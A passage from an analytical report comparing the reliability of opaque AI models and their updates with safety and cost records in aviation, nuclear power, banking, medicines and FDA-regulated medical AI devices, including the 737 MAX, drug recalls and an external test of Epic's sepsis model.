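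Hindsight also makes some warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its expert testers, but did not say how often they had doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance that the update is bad is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%.

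On these invented figures, a company that blocked every such update would reject about three good ones for each bad one. When testers have doubts, testing further would probably make more sense than automatically blocking the release.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all changes, including those that caused no trouble. OpenAI comes closest to giving one, reporting that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launch. If one of the five was faulty, and the five are typical, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 72%. Any unnoticed fault would raise the number of faulty updates. The reports on Claude do not give the number of other changes Anthropic made during the same months.

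Companies also choose which faults to write about. Suppose a company repairs 90 faults in one day each and another ten in 30 days each. The average is 3.9 days, but readers will calculate an average of 30 if the company reports only the slow repairs. Undiscovered faults create the opposite bias, because they last even longer and appear in no report.

For a similar reason, the table may underrepresent faults in the weights. A company can give the date, cause and fix for a bug in its server software. A fault in the weights may show up only as an odd habit that disappears with the next model, and the company may never investigate it. The six faults in surrounding software show that such faults can be serious and slow to find, but one in seven is not a reliable estimate of the share of faults caused by weights.

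## What aircraft, nuclear power and banking show about complexity

AI companies' incident reports aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, but aviation, nuclear power and banking have much longer records. Those records can show whether complicated systems become more dangerous or more expensive over time, although each industry differs from AI in ways that limit the comparison.

### Why some accidents may be unavoidable

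In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which about half of a reactor's core melted.

In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explains that four things failed at the plant. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Staff could have handled any one of these failures. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident worked out what was wrong.

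Perrow's theory of "normal" accidents applies to systems that meet two conditions. Their interactions are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, so the trouble spreads before anyone can understand it. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they happen very rarely. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for people to see what has failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. Perrow classed nuclear plants and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled.

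Adding safety devices may not make a system safer. If a plant has 100 parts, one more creates 100 new pairs of parts that might affect each other. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe how a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

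Backup parts can also fail together. Suppose each of two valves fails once in 100 uses, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 925. If the failures were independent, it would be one in 10,000. The second valve still helps, but an engineer who assumed independence would overestimate its benefit almost elevenfold.

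Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once. Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because backup parts are only one way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one or remove unnecessary connections, which often makes the design simpler.

### Organisations with few accidents

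Some organisations seem to run dangerous operations for years with very few serious accidents. Researchers now call them high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) studied three: an electricity grid, air traffic control and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

The carriers were the most surprising case, because their crews were young and almost everyone aboard was replaced within about 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues attributed the carriers' record partly to constant training, which made each ship resemble a large school. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights if something looked dangerous, and nobody punished a sailor who turned out to be wrong. Crews changed their methods only after a unit had demonstrated an improvement in the field. When one ship's preparation was cut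 by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise.

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy had far fewer aircraft in 2015, so its accident rate fell less sharply than its total losses.

Critics doubt that high-reliability organisations refute Perrow. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. This supports Perrow's advice to loosen coupling. Leveson and colleagues add that carrier landings have a high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. The high-reliability researchers reported that staff in these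 organisations knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing", whereas nobody knows that much about a language model's weights.

The original studies examined only parts of larger organisations, as *Organizing for Reliability* points out, and safe flight operations don't show that the rest of the Navy works equally well. Still, an AI company could adopt some of the carriers' practices without understanding its models any better, such as letting any tester halt a release without penalty. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt "slightly off" in April 2025 had no such power, as far as OpenAI's account shows.

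### Why Perrow's theory is hard to test

Normal accident theory holds that some accidents are rare but unavoidable, and almost no safety record could disprove it. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) gives two reasons. A long period without an accident doesn't rule one out tomorrow, and researchers can often decide whether an event was a normal accident by drawing the system's boundaries differently. Silvast and Kelman still recommend teaching the theory to people who design technology.

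Perrow himself admitted, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have judged how complex and coupled some industries were partly from how often they had accidents. If so, those industries' accident records can't confirm his theory. Leveson and colleagues also object to treating every system in an industry as equally complex, since engineers can choose different designs for the same job.

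The industries Perrow called complex and tightly coupled do not always have the most accidents. Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, while mining, which he placed much lower on both scales, has a long record of deaths. This is evidence against his theory if it predicts which industries have the most accidents, but Perrow never claimed that normal accidents were common. In his encyclopedia entry, he says the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that a theory this narrow explains only a very small share of accidents.

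*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that researchers had made very few attempts to test normal accident theory. One test, Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), compared 70 American oil refineries over five years and found that a refinery's resources were related to how often it accidentally released hazardous substances (p = 0.01). Wolf treats scarce resources as a cause of tight coupling, because they leave managers with less slack. However, a refinery short of money may also neglect ordinary maintenance, which would cause leaks whether or not Perrow's theory is right.

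A better test would measure the complexity and coupling of individual designs before looking at their accidents, and compare only designs with similar hazards. Researchers could test AI products the same way, by counting the connections between each product's prompts, tools and filters, then recording how many faults spread from one part to another.

### The safety record of commercial aircraft

Commercial aviation is the strongest evidence that complicated machines can become safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides passenger and cargo jets into four generations:

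| Generation | In service from | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, with dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that carry out the pilot's commands and prevent some dangerous manoeuvres | 0.04 |

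The rates are ten-year averages. For the first two generations, they come from the end of each generation's period of heavy use, around 1981 and 2008. Airports, training and weather forecasts have improved since then, so the fall can't all be due to the new technology.

Third- and fourth-generation aircraft fly alongside each other today, which makes them easier to compare. But Airbus is comparing its own products with its rivals', since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also counts the Boeing 737 MAX as third-generation and leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, a fourth-generation aircraft, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. If each generation made about 130 million flights over the decade, moving the two fatal MAX crashes to the fourth generation and adding the Air India crash would cut the third generation's disadvantage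 from about 3.5 times to about twice.

Changes in the rates of particular kinds of accident give better evidence about the technology. Airbus reports that the rate at which crews flew working aircraft into the ground was 87% lower for the third generation, which introduced terrain warnings, than for the second. The rate of loss of control in flight was 91% lower for the fourth generation, whose computers limit dangerous manoeuvres, than for the third. These safety devices made aircraft more complicated, but they seem to have prevented far more accidents than they caused.

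Other counts also show that flying is very safe, though they use different definitions of an accident. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. It counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, some involving propeller aircraft, whereas Airbus counted three. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year from 2020 to 2024. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds that the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in the last decade than in the one before, while flights rose by 22%.

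Better machines are only part of the explanation. Aviation also has institutions that find faults and make sure operators repair them:

- Certification: a regulator must approve a design before it carries passengers. Since tests alone can't confirm that failures are rare enough, manufacturers also have to analyse how each part could fail.
- Incident reporting: American pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. They usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional.
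- Independent investigation: in the United States, a separate agency investigates accidents and publishes the causes, so the regulator does not judge its own decisions.
- Mandatory repairs: the regulator can order every operator of an aircraft type to fix a fault by a deadline.

Conventional software mostly lacks the last of these, and known faults often go unrepaired for months. Aviation's institutions developed alongside the aircraft, so nobody can say how much of the improvement each one produced. The record therefore supports relying on complex machines where institutions are strong, but provides little evidence about relying on them elsewhere.

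### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when these institutions fail. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a control function, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail's control surface each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The company asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within seconds and respond with a procedure they already knew.

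On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 189 people. Airlines then learned that MCAS existed, and the FAA ordered them to remind pilots of the procedure. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. American accident investigators later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without the many other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

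According to the House transport committee's report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US regulator, the FAA, estimated after the first crash that without a repair the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around the world grounded it only after the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. The repaired function compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each event and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

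MCAS was ordinary software that Boeing's engineers could read, but it was completely opaque to the pilots. The crashes don't fit Perrow's theory neatly, because a single failed sensor could start the sequence and engineers could have prevented this by having MCAS use both sensors. Perrow would probably call relying on one sensor an avoidable mistake. The case supports his warning about added devices, since Boeing introduced MCAS to make the aircraft handle more predictably.

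Accident counts alone would be weak evidence against the MAX's design. Boeing's figures up to 2025 show 0.27 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million MAX flights, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737s. The MAX's rate is based on two crashes in about 7.4 million flights. If the MAX were exactly as safe as its predecessor, there would still be about a 12% chance of at least two such crashes in that many flights. Investigators didn't need more crash data because the flight recorders showed MCAS doing the same thing on both flights. An AI supplier's logs rarely show a cause so directly.

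### What made nuclear plants expensive

Nuclear power is a useful test of whether complexity raises costs, because similar reactors have had very different costs in different countries. Researchers usually compare "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles reactor construction costs for seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States from the late 1960s and more gently in France. In South Korea, which began with imported designs and later built a series of similar plants of its own, they fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. All three countries relied mainly on water-cooled reactors of the same broad type, so the complexity of that technology can't by itself explain why costs rose in the United States and France but fell in South Korea.

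The figures are open to dispute. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight costs leave out the cost of delays. At 7% interest, a $5 billion plant with spending spread evenly over construction would cost about $6.0 billion in total if it took five years to build and $7.2 billion if it took ten. The South Korean figures also came from the state-owned power company, and outsiders could not check them.

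Researchers also disagree about France. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, estimated that the cost per unit of capacity more than tripled over the programme. In 2012, France's national auditor published actual costs, which showed a much smaller increase. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, used the new figures and found that larger reactors cost more, but that costs fell as the builder repeated a design of the same size and type.

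This suggests that a lack of standard designs is an important part of the explanation. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) compared France with the United States and found that experience with a design reduced the cost of later plants only when the same engineering firm built them. Building fewer kinds of reactor at the same time shortened construction, which also reduced costs. Innovation made plants more expensive.

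Regulation explains part of the American increase. After Three Mile Island, new safety rules forced builders to change half-finished plants. But Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from work outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labour. The cost of the building that contains the reactor had more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. Workers on recent projects were also much less productive than the industry had expected.

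Complexity may still have raised costs indirectly. A new rule about one pipe costs more to meet if the pipe's route determines where the cables and walls go. Such coupling between parts would then be a cause of the added cost even where the accounts show only extra supervision and delay. The studies didn't measure coupling, so they can't show how large this effect was.

A standard design can also repeat a flaw in every reactor that uses it. In late 2021 the French power company EDF found cracks in the pipes of a reactor at Civaux and shut all four reactors of that type. It later found similar cracks in other reactors, and France's nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than 30 years. Businesses that share a language model face the same risk, although its supplier can send them all a new version far more quickly than EDF could replace pipes.

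Nuclear construction is otherwise a poor guide to the cost of AI. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the closest parallel to building a plant is developing a new version. South Korea's experience suggests that suppliers might save money by changing their methods less between versions, but they would give up some of the improvements customers are paying for.

### Simple and complex rules for banks

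In banking the question is whether a simple measure can judge a complicated institution. Bank regulators want to know whether a bank has enough capital, the money its owners stand to lose before depositors do. The simpler measure is

leverage ratio = capital / total assets.

The more complex one multiplies each asset by a weight for its risk:

risk-weighted ratio = capital / (weight₁ × asset₁ + weight₂ × asset₂ + …).

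Suppose two banks each have $5 billion of capital. One holds $100 billion of mortgages with a risk weight of 35%, and the other holds $50 billion of business loans with a risk weight of 100%.

| | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Loss on assets that uses up the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage bank | 5% | 14.3% | 5% |
| Business lender | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The risk-weighted ratio makes the mortgage bank look stronger, and the bank is stronger if mortgages are that much safer. If house prices collapse and the weight turns out to be wrong, a 5% loss ruins the bank.

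In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England described how international banking rules had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600 after the financial crisis. They also tested which measures would have predicted the failures in that crisis among roughly 100 of the world's largest banks. The leverage ratio at the end of 2006 helped separate the banks that failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio did not do so reliably.

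They explained this partly by the danger of fitting a complicated rule to limited data. If a statistical model estimates k numbers from n cases, chance errors in those estimates add roughly

(k / n) × the variance of the noise

to its prediction error. With 100 banks, estimating two numbers adds 2% of the noise and estimating 40 adds 40%. The longer rule has to capture a great deal of real detail to make up for this. With 10,000 banks, the 40 numbers would add only 0.4%, and the longer rule might easily win.

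Later tests mostly confirmed that simple measures are useful but did not show that one measure is enough. *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) also found that the leverage ratio did better than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks, and that a short series of yes-or-no questions could compete with more complex statistical methods. *The more the merrier?* (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021) tested combinations of measures on banks from the same crisis. Using the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding together gave fewer false alarms than using any one of them alone, for the same share of failures caught.

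All three studies used the same crisis, so their results aren't independent. Some of the banks counted as failures were rescued by governments, and the decision to rescue a bank is partly political. The simple rule might also have worked less well if regulators had relied on it. A bank that has to satisfy only a leverage ratio can increase its expected profit by swapping safe assets for risky ones, because the ratio treats them alike. Using both measures makes this harder.

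The statistical argument applies to the tests that businesses use to judge language models, but not to the models themselves, which learn from enormous amounts of text. A shop that combines 40 measurements of its AI assistant into one safety score, with weights estimated from 100 past incidents, would probably do better with a few simple measures, such as the share of refunds wrongly granted.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

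The three industries differ from language models in several respects that affect how much their records can show:

| | Aircraft | Nuclear plants | Banks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory that predicts behaviour | Well-tested physics | Well-tested physics | Partial, because people react to rules | None that predicts individual answers |
| Replaceable parts | Most | Many, slowly | Some, such as loans that a bank can sell | Surrounding software, but not pieces of the weights |
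| Usual life of a design | Decades | Decades | Years for rules, less for financial products | Months to a few years |
| Shared incident data | Extensive | Extensive | Mostly confidential | Mostly voluntary |
| Adversaries | Uncommon | Uncommon | Fraudsters, and banks that exploit the rules | Routine |

Engineers can use physics to calculate the force on a wing in a storm that no test pilot has flown through, and mechanics can replace a faulty sensor knowing that the wing is unaffected. A company that fine-tunes a language model cannot calculate how it will behave in untested situations or know that the rest of its behavior is unaffected. Aviation's success in repairing faults one at a time is therefore weak evidence about whether repairs to a model's weights will work as well. It is more relevant evidence for the software around the model, where engineers can replace a filter or tool and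 inspect its connections.

Slow change has also helped aviation by keeping experience with a design useful for decades. The Airbus A320 has been in service since 1988, so today's passengers benefit from the work of investigators who found faults in the 1990s. Experience with a language model can build up faster, because one model may handle more conversations in a day than airlines make flights in a year. But much of that experience loses its value when the supplier replaces the model.

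Aviation's figures also leave out deliberate attacks, the kind of failure that matters most for AI security. Airbus excludes sabotage, terrorism and military attacks from its accident rates, so those rates show how well aircraft withstand mistakes and worn parts, but not how a system would fare against people who search for its weaknesses. Banking is a closer comparison because banks adapt to whatever their regulators measure.

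Shared incident data is the easiest of these advantages for AI companies to copy, because it doesn't depend on understanding the weights. If companies had to report serious faults to an independent body, each could check its own models for faults that others had found. The body could also ask how many updates caused no trouble and calculate a failure rate, which today's voluntary reports lack.

Every one of these records also favours technologies that survived. Suppose half of all flights use aircraft designs that have one fatal accident per million flights, and the other half use designs that have five. The average is three. Once airlines stop flying the worse designs, the average falls to one, although nobody has made any aircraft safer. The de Havilland Comet, the first passenger jet, lost its permission to fly in 1954 after two Comets broke up in the air. Airbus's statistics begin in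 1958, so they include the redesigned Comet but not those crashes.

The same bias affects which industries people compare with AI. They choose airliners because airliners became safe. Passenger airships never became safe, and airlines gave up on them after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.

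## How medicines and medical AI are trusted without a known mechanism

Medicine is a closer comparison for opaque AI than aviation is, because doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work, while aircraft engineers can rely on well-tested physics. Medical regulators also have to decide what evidence to require when a company wants to update an AI product.

### The argument from unexplained treatments

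Some ethicists use medicine's history to defend opaque models. They contrast medicine with bridge engineering, where the theory is nearly complete, so an engineer's explanation of what each beam does is good evidence that the bridge will stand. Theories of disease are much less complete. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for more than 50 years without being sure why it works. A doctor's own judgement can be just as hard to inspect, since it draws on experience the doctor may not be able to put into words.

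Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop it from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, more than 18,000 people at high risk of lung cancer took either a supplement that researchers expected to protect them or a placebo. The supplement group developed 28% more lung cancers, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

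The ethicists conclude that where theory is weak, doctors should judge a model by its measured accuracy and use it only for the task it was tested on. Insisting on a readable model would harm patients whenever that model was less accurate, although Rudin's results suggest that readable models are often at least as accurate on structured data.

Accuracy tests can miss patterns that make a model dangerous to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks made the best predictions, but a program that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have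 endangered patients with asthma. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them.

Defenders of opaque models point out that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested. But tests on past patients' records would not have exposed the danger. A trial in which the model controlled admissions could have exposed it, at some risk to the patients, but reading the rule was quicker and harmed nobody.

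Other philosophers object that a model helps patients only through what doctors do with its output, so a slightly less accurate model might save more lives if doctors understood it better. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that explanations that only approximate a model's reasoning can make doctors and AI more accurate together. The experiments on explanations described earlier offer little support for this, but most of their participants were not doctors.

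### Two drugs after approval

Modafinil keeps people awake, but its American label says that nobody knows how. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, after trials with more than 500 narcolepsy patients showed that it kept them awake better than a placebo.

After modafinil was approved, doctors began to report rare but life-threatening skin reactions. According to the label, no serious rash had occurred among 4,264 adults in clinical trials. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to one in 1,400, or about 700 cases among a million users. In 2007 the FDA strengthened the warning and advised patients to stop taking the drug at the first sign of a rash. This left the drug itself unchanged, much as adding a filter around an AI model leaves its weights unchanged. The FDA didn't need to know how modafinil works to choose this remedy.

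Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, had a much worse outcome even though its mechanism was known. Chemists designed it to block an enzyme involved in inflammation while sparing a related one that protects the stomach. It caused fewer stomach problems than older painkillers. But in a later trial of 2,586 people, 46 of those who took it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of those who took a placebo. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval.

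Knowing the mechanism was still useful. By 1999 pharmacologists had found that drugs of this type suppress a substance that helps to prevent blood clots, and had warned that they might harm the heart. Researchers therefore had a reason to look for a particular harm, but only a trial could show how common it was. Readable models seem to help in much the same way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see how their pricing model worked, so they could choose an apartment that it would misprice.

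### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, first published in 2019, Zittrain (2022) agrees that it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody can explain how it works. He is concerned about what happens as unexplained answers accumulate. He calls the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why "intellectual debt". Sometimes the explanation comes later. Aspirin dates from 1897, and Zittrain says it was explained in 1995, although the pharmacologist John Vane had worked out the main part of the mechanism by 1971.

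Without a theory of how a system works, people get no warning when it meets a case it can't handle. Zittrain describes students who altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence. Good average accuracy doesn't protect against such inputs, and it may encourage people to stop checking.

Another danger arises when systems depend on one another's answers. In 2011 a biologist found an ordinary used book about flies on Amazon for $1.7 million. Two sellers were setting their prices automatically. Each day, one charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.27059 times the first one's. Together, the two rules multiplied the price by

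0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

each day. At that rate, a $40 book reaches $1.7 million in about 45 days. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller's price had stayed fixed.

The example is strong evidence that coupling is dangerous, but not that opacity is. Each rule was one line of arithmetic, and anyone who saw both could have predicted the result. Opaque models could make such failures harder to predict, because nobody could calculate the result in advance. Zittrain expects this, but he gives no case of it happening.

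He compares the problem to drug interactions. Twenty drugs form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more, so companies can't test them all before approval. Doctors discover many interactions only after patients have taken the drugs together. Software adds a further difficulty because, unlike a test of two drugs, a test of two models may become invalid when either is updated. If 20 models use one another's output and each changes once a month, retesting each changed model with the other 19 would take 380 tests a month, even without testing larger combinations.

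Zittrain suggests keeping a "balance sheet" of the places where people rely on unexplained answers. He also wants companies to deposit important models and data where academics can study them. He does not ask people to stop using such models, and he would worry less about one that invents pizza recipes than about one that gives medical advice.

### Approving updates in advance

A modafinil tablet made today contains the same molecule as the tablets in the original trials, so the results still apply to it. Similarly, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time, assumes that it will stay largely the same, and generally requires a new submission when changes are needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most makers of AI devices have adapted to these rules. *AEGIS* notes that they generally lock their models after authorisation,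 and that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026.

A fixed model avoids negative flips but also keeps its faults. In 2022 Congress created another option, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its original application and, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), should describe:

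- the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner
- how it will develop, test and release each change
- what effects the changes could have, including any risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the guidance, note that other modifications can still require one. A plan also does not let a model keep learning by itself, take on a new medical purpose or be swapped freely for another, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition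 must be.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has already had an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the targets set for the original on sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the program detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the program correctly clears). The developers tested the new version on patients whose data they had not used for retraining. They also checked that it did no worse than the old version in particular groups of patients.

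None of these checks requires anyone to understand the weights. They don't rule out negative flips, since two versions with the same sensitivity can miss different patients. But they make it harder for a maker to choose a flattering test after seeing the results, because it has to name the test and the passing score beforehand.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of those plans, the public records covered all four items the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the methods, the assessment of effects and how the maker would notify users.

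*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reported a different count, finding plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Inconsistent FDA records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, and for nine of them the agency's database did not match its summary of the device.

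The radiology study also found that no public summary described continuous monitoring or stated how far performance would have to fall before the maker retrained the model. The confidential plans may contain such details. If they don't, a plan controls how a maker changes its model but does little to show when the model needs changing. The FDA's reports of harmful events may not show this either, because, as *AEGIS* points out, no one has to report a gradual loss of accuracy.

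### What recalls reveal

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls. The records include some software repairs, because a recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it from the market.

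Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate in an earlier study of medical devices in general. Many AI devices were too new to have had late recalls, which would inflate the early share. But in an estimate that allows for differences in age, about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and another 3.1% had their first recall over the next two years combined. The risk therefore seems highest at the start, which suggests faults that better testing before release might have caught.

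Nearly all the devices were cleared through the 510(k) route, which does not require makers to test a device on new patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 3% of validated devices were recalled, about 8% of the others would be. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

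Later evidence makes the link with validation less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, most of which were probably also in the earlier sample:

| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without a clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Clinical study unknown | 180 | 7.2% |
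| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Hardware made the biggest difference. After the researchers adjusted for it and other features, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, though both estimates were very uncertain. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so it may explain part of their result. But the later study may have understated the benefit of validation, because its statistical method shrinks uncertain effects towards zero.

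Neither study recorded how opaque each device's model was. The low recall rate for software-only devices is some evidence that the models did not cause most recalls, although faults in a program with few users may go unreported.

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, reviewed the causes makers gave for 162 recalls of AI devices. Makers blamed 42% on software design, which can include ordinary code as well as a trained model. They blamed seven recalls, or about 4%, on changes to software, compared with 3% of recalls of software-related devices in general. These figures are weak evidence about the safety of updating an AI model, because makers rarely update the models in these devices.

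Makers were still investigating 23% of the AI recalls, compared with 9% of recalls for all devices cleared through the same route. Opaque models could be harder to diagnose, which would explain the difference. But AI recalls tend to be more recent, so makers have had less time to close them. Comparing AI and conventional devices recalled in the same month would help separate these explanations.

### A sepsis model that missed most cases

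Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although the FDA had not authorised it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had reported that the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76–83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the alert setting the hospital used, the results were:

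| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. These results come from one hospital system, and Epic argued that hospitals needed to adjust the alert setting for their own patients. Adjusting it would have reduced missed cases but added false alarms, or the reverse. It could not have improved the 63% figure, which does not depend on the setting.

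Timing probably explains part of the gap. The model scored much better when the researchers also counted predictions made shortly after sepsis began, when a warning is less useful. The news site STAT later reported that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A model that relies on this input may appear to predict sepsis when it is partly detecting that a doctor already suspects it.

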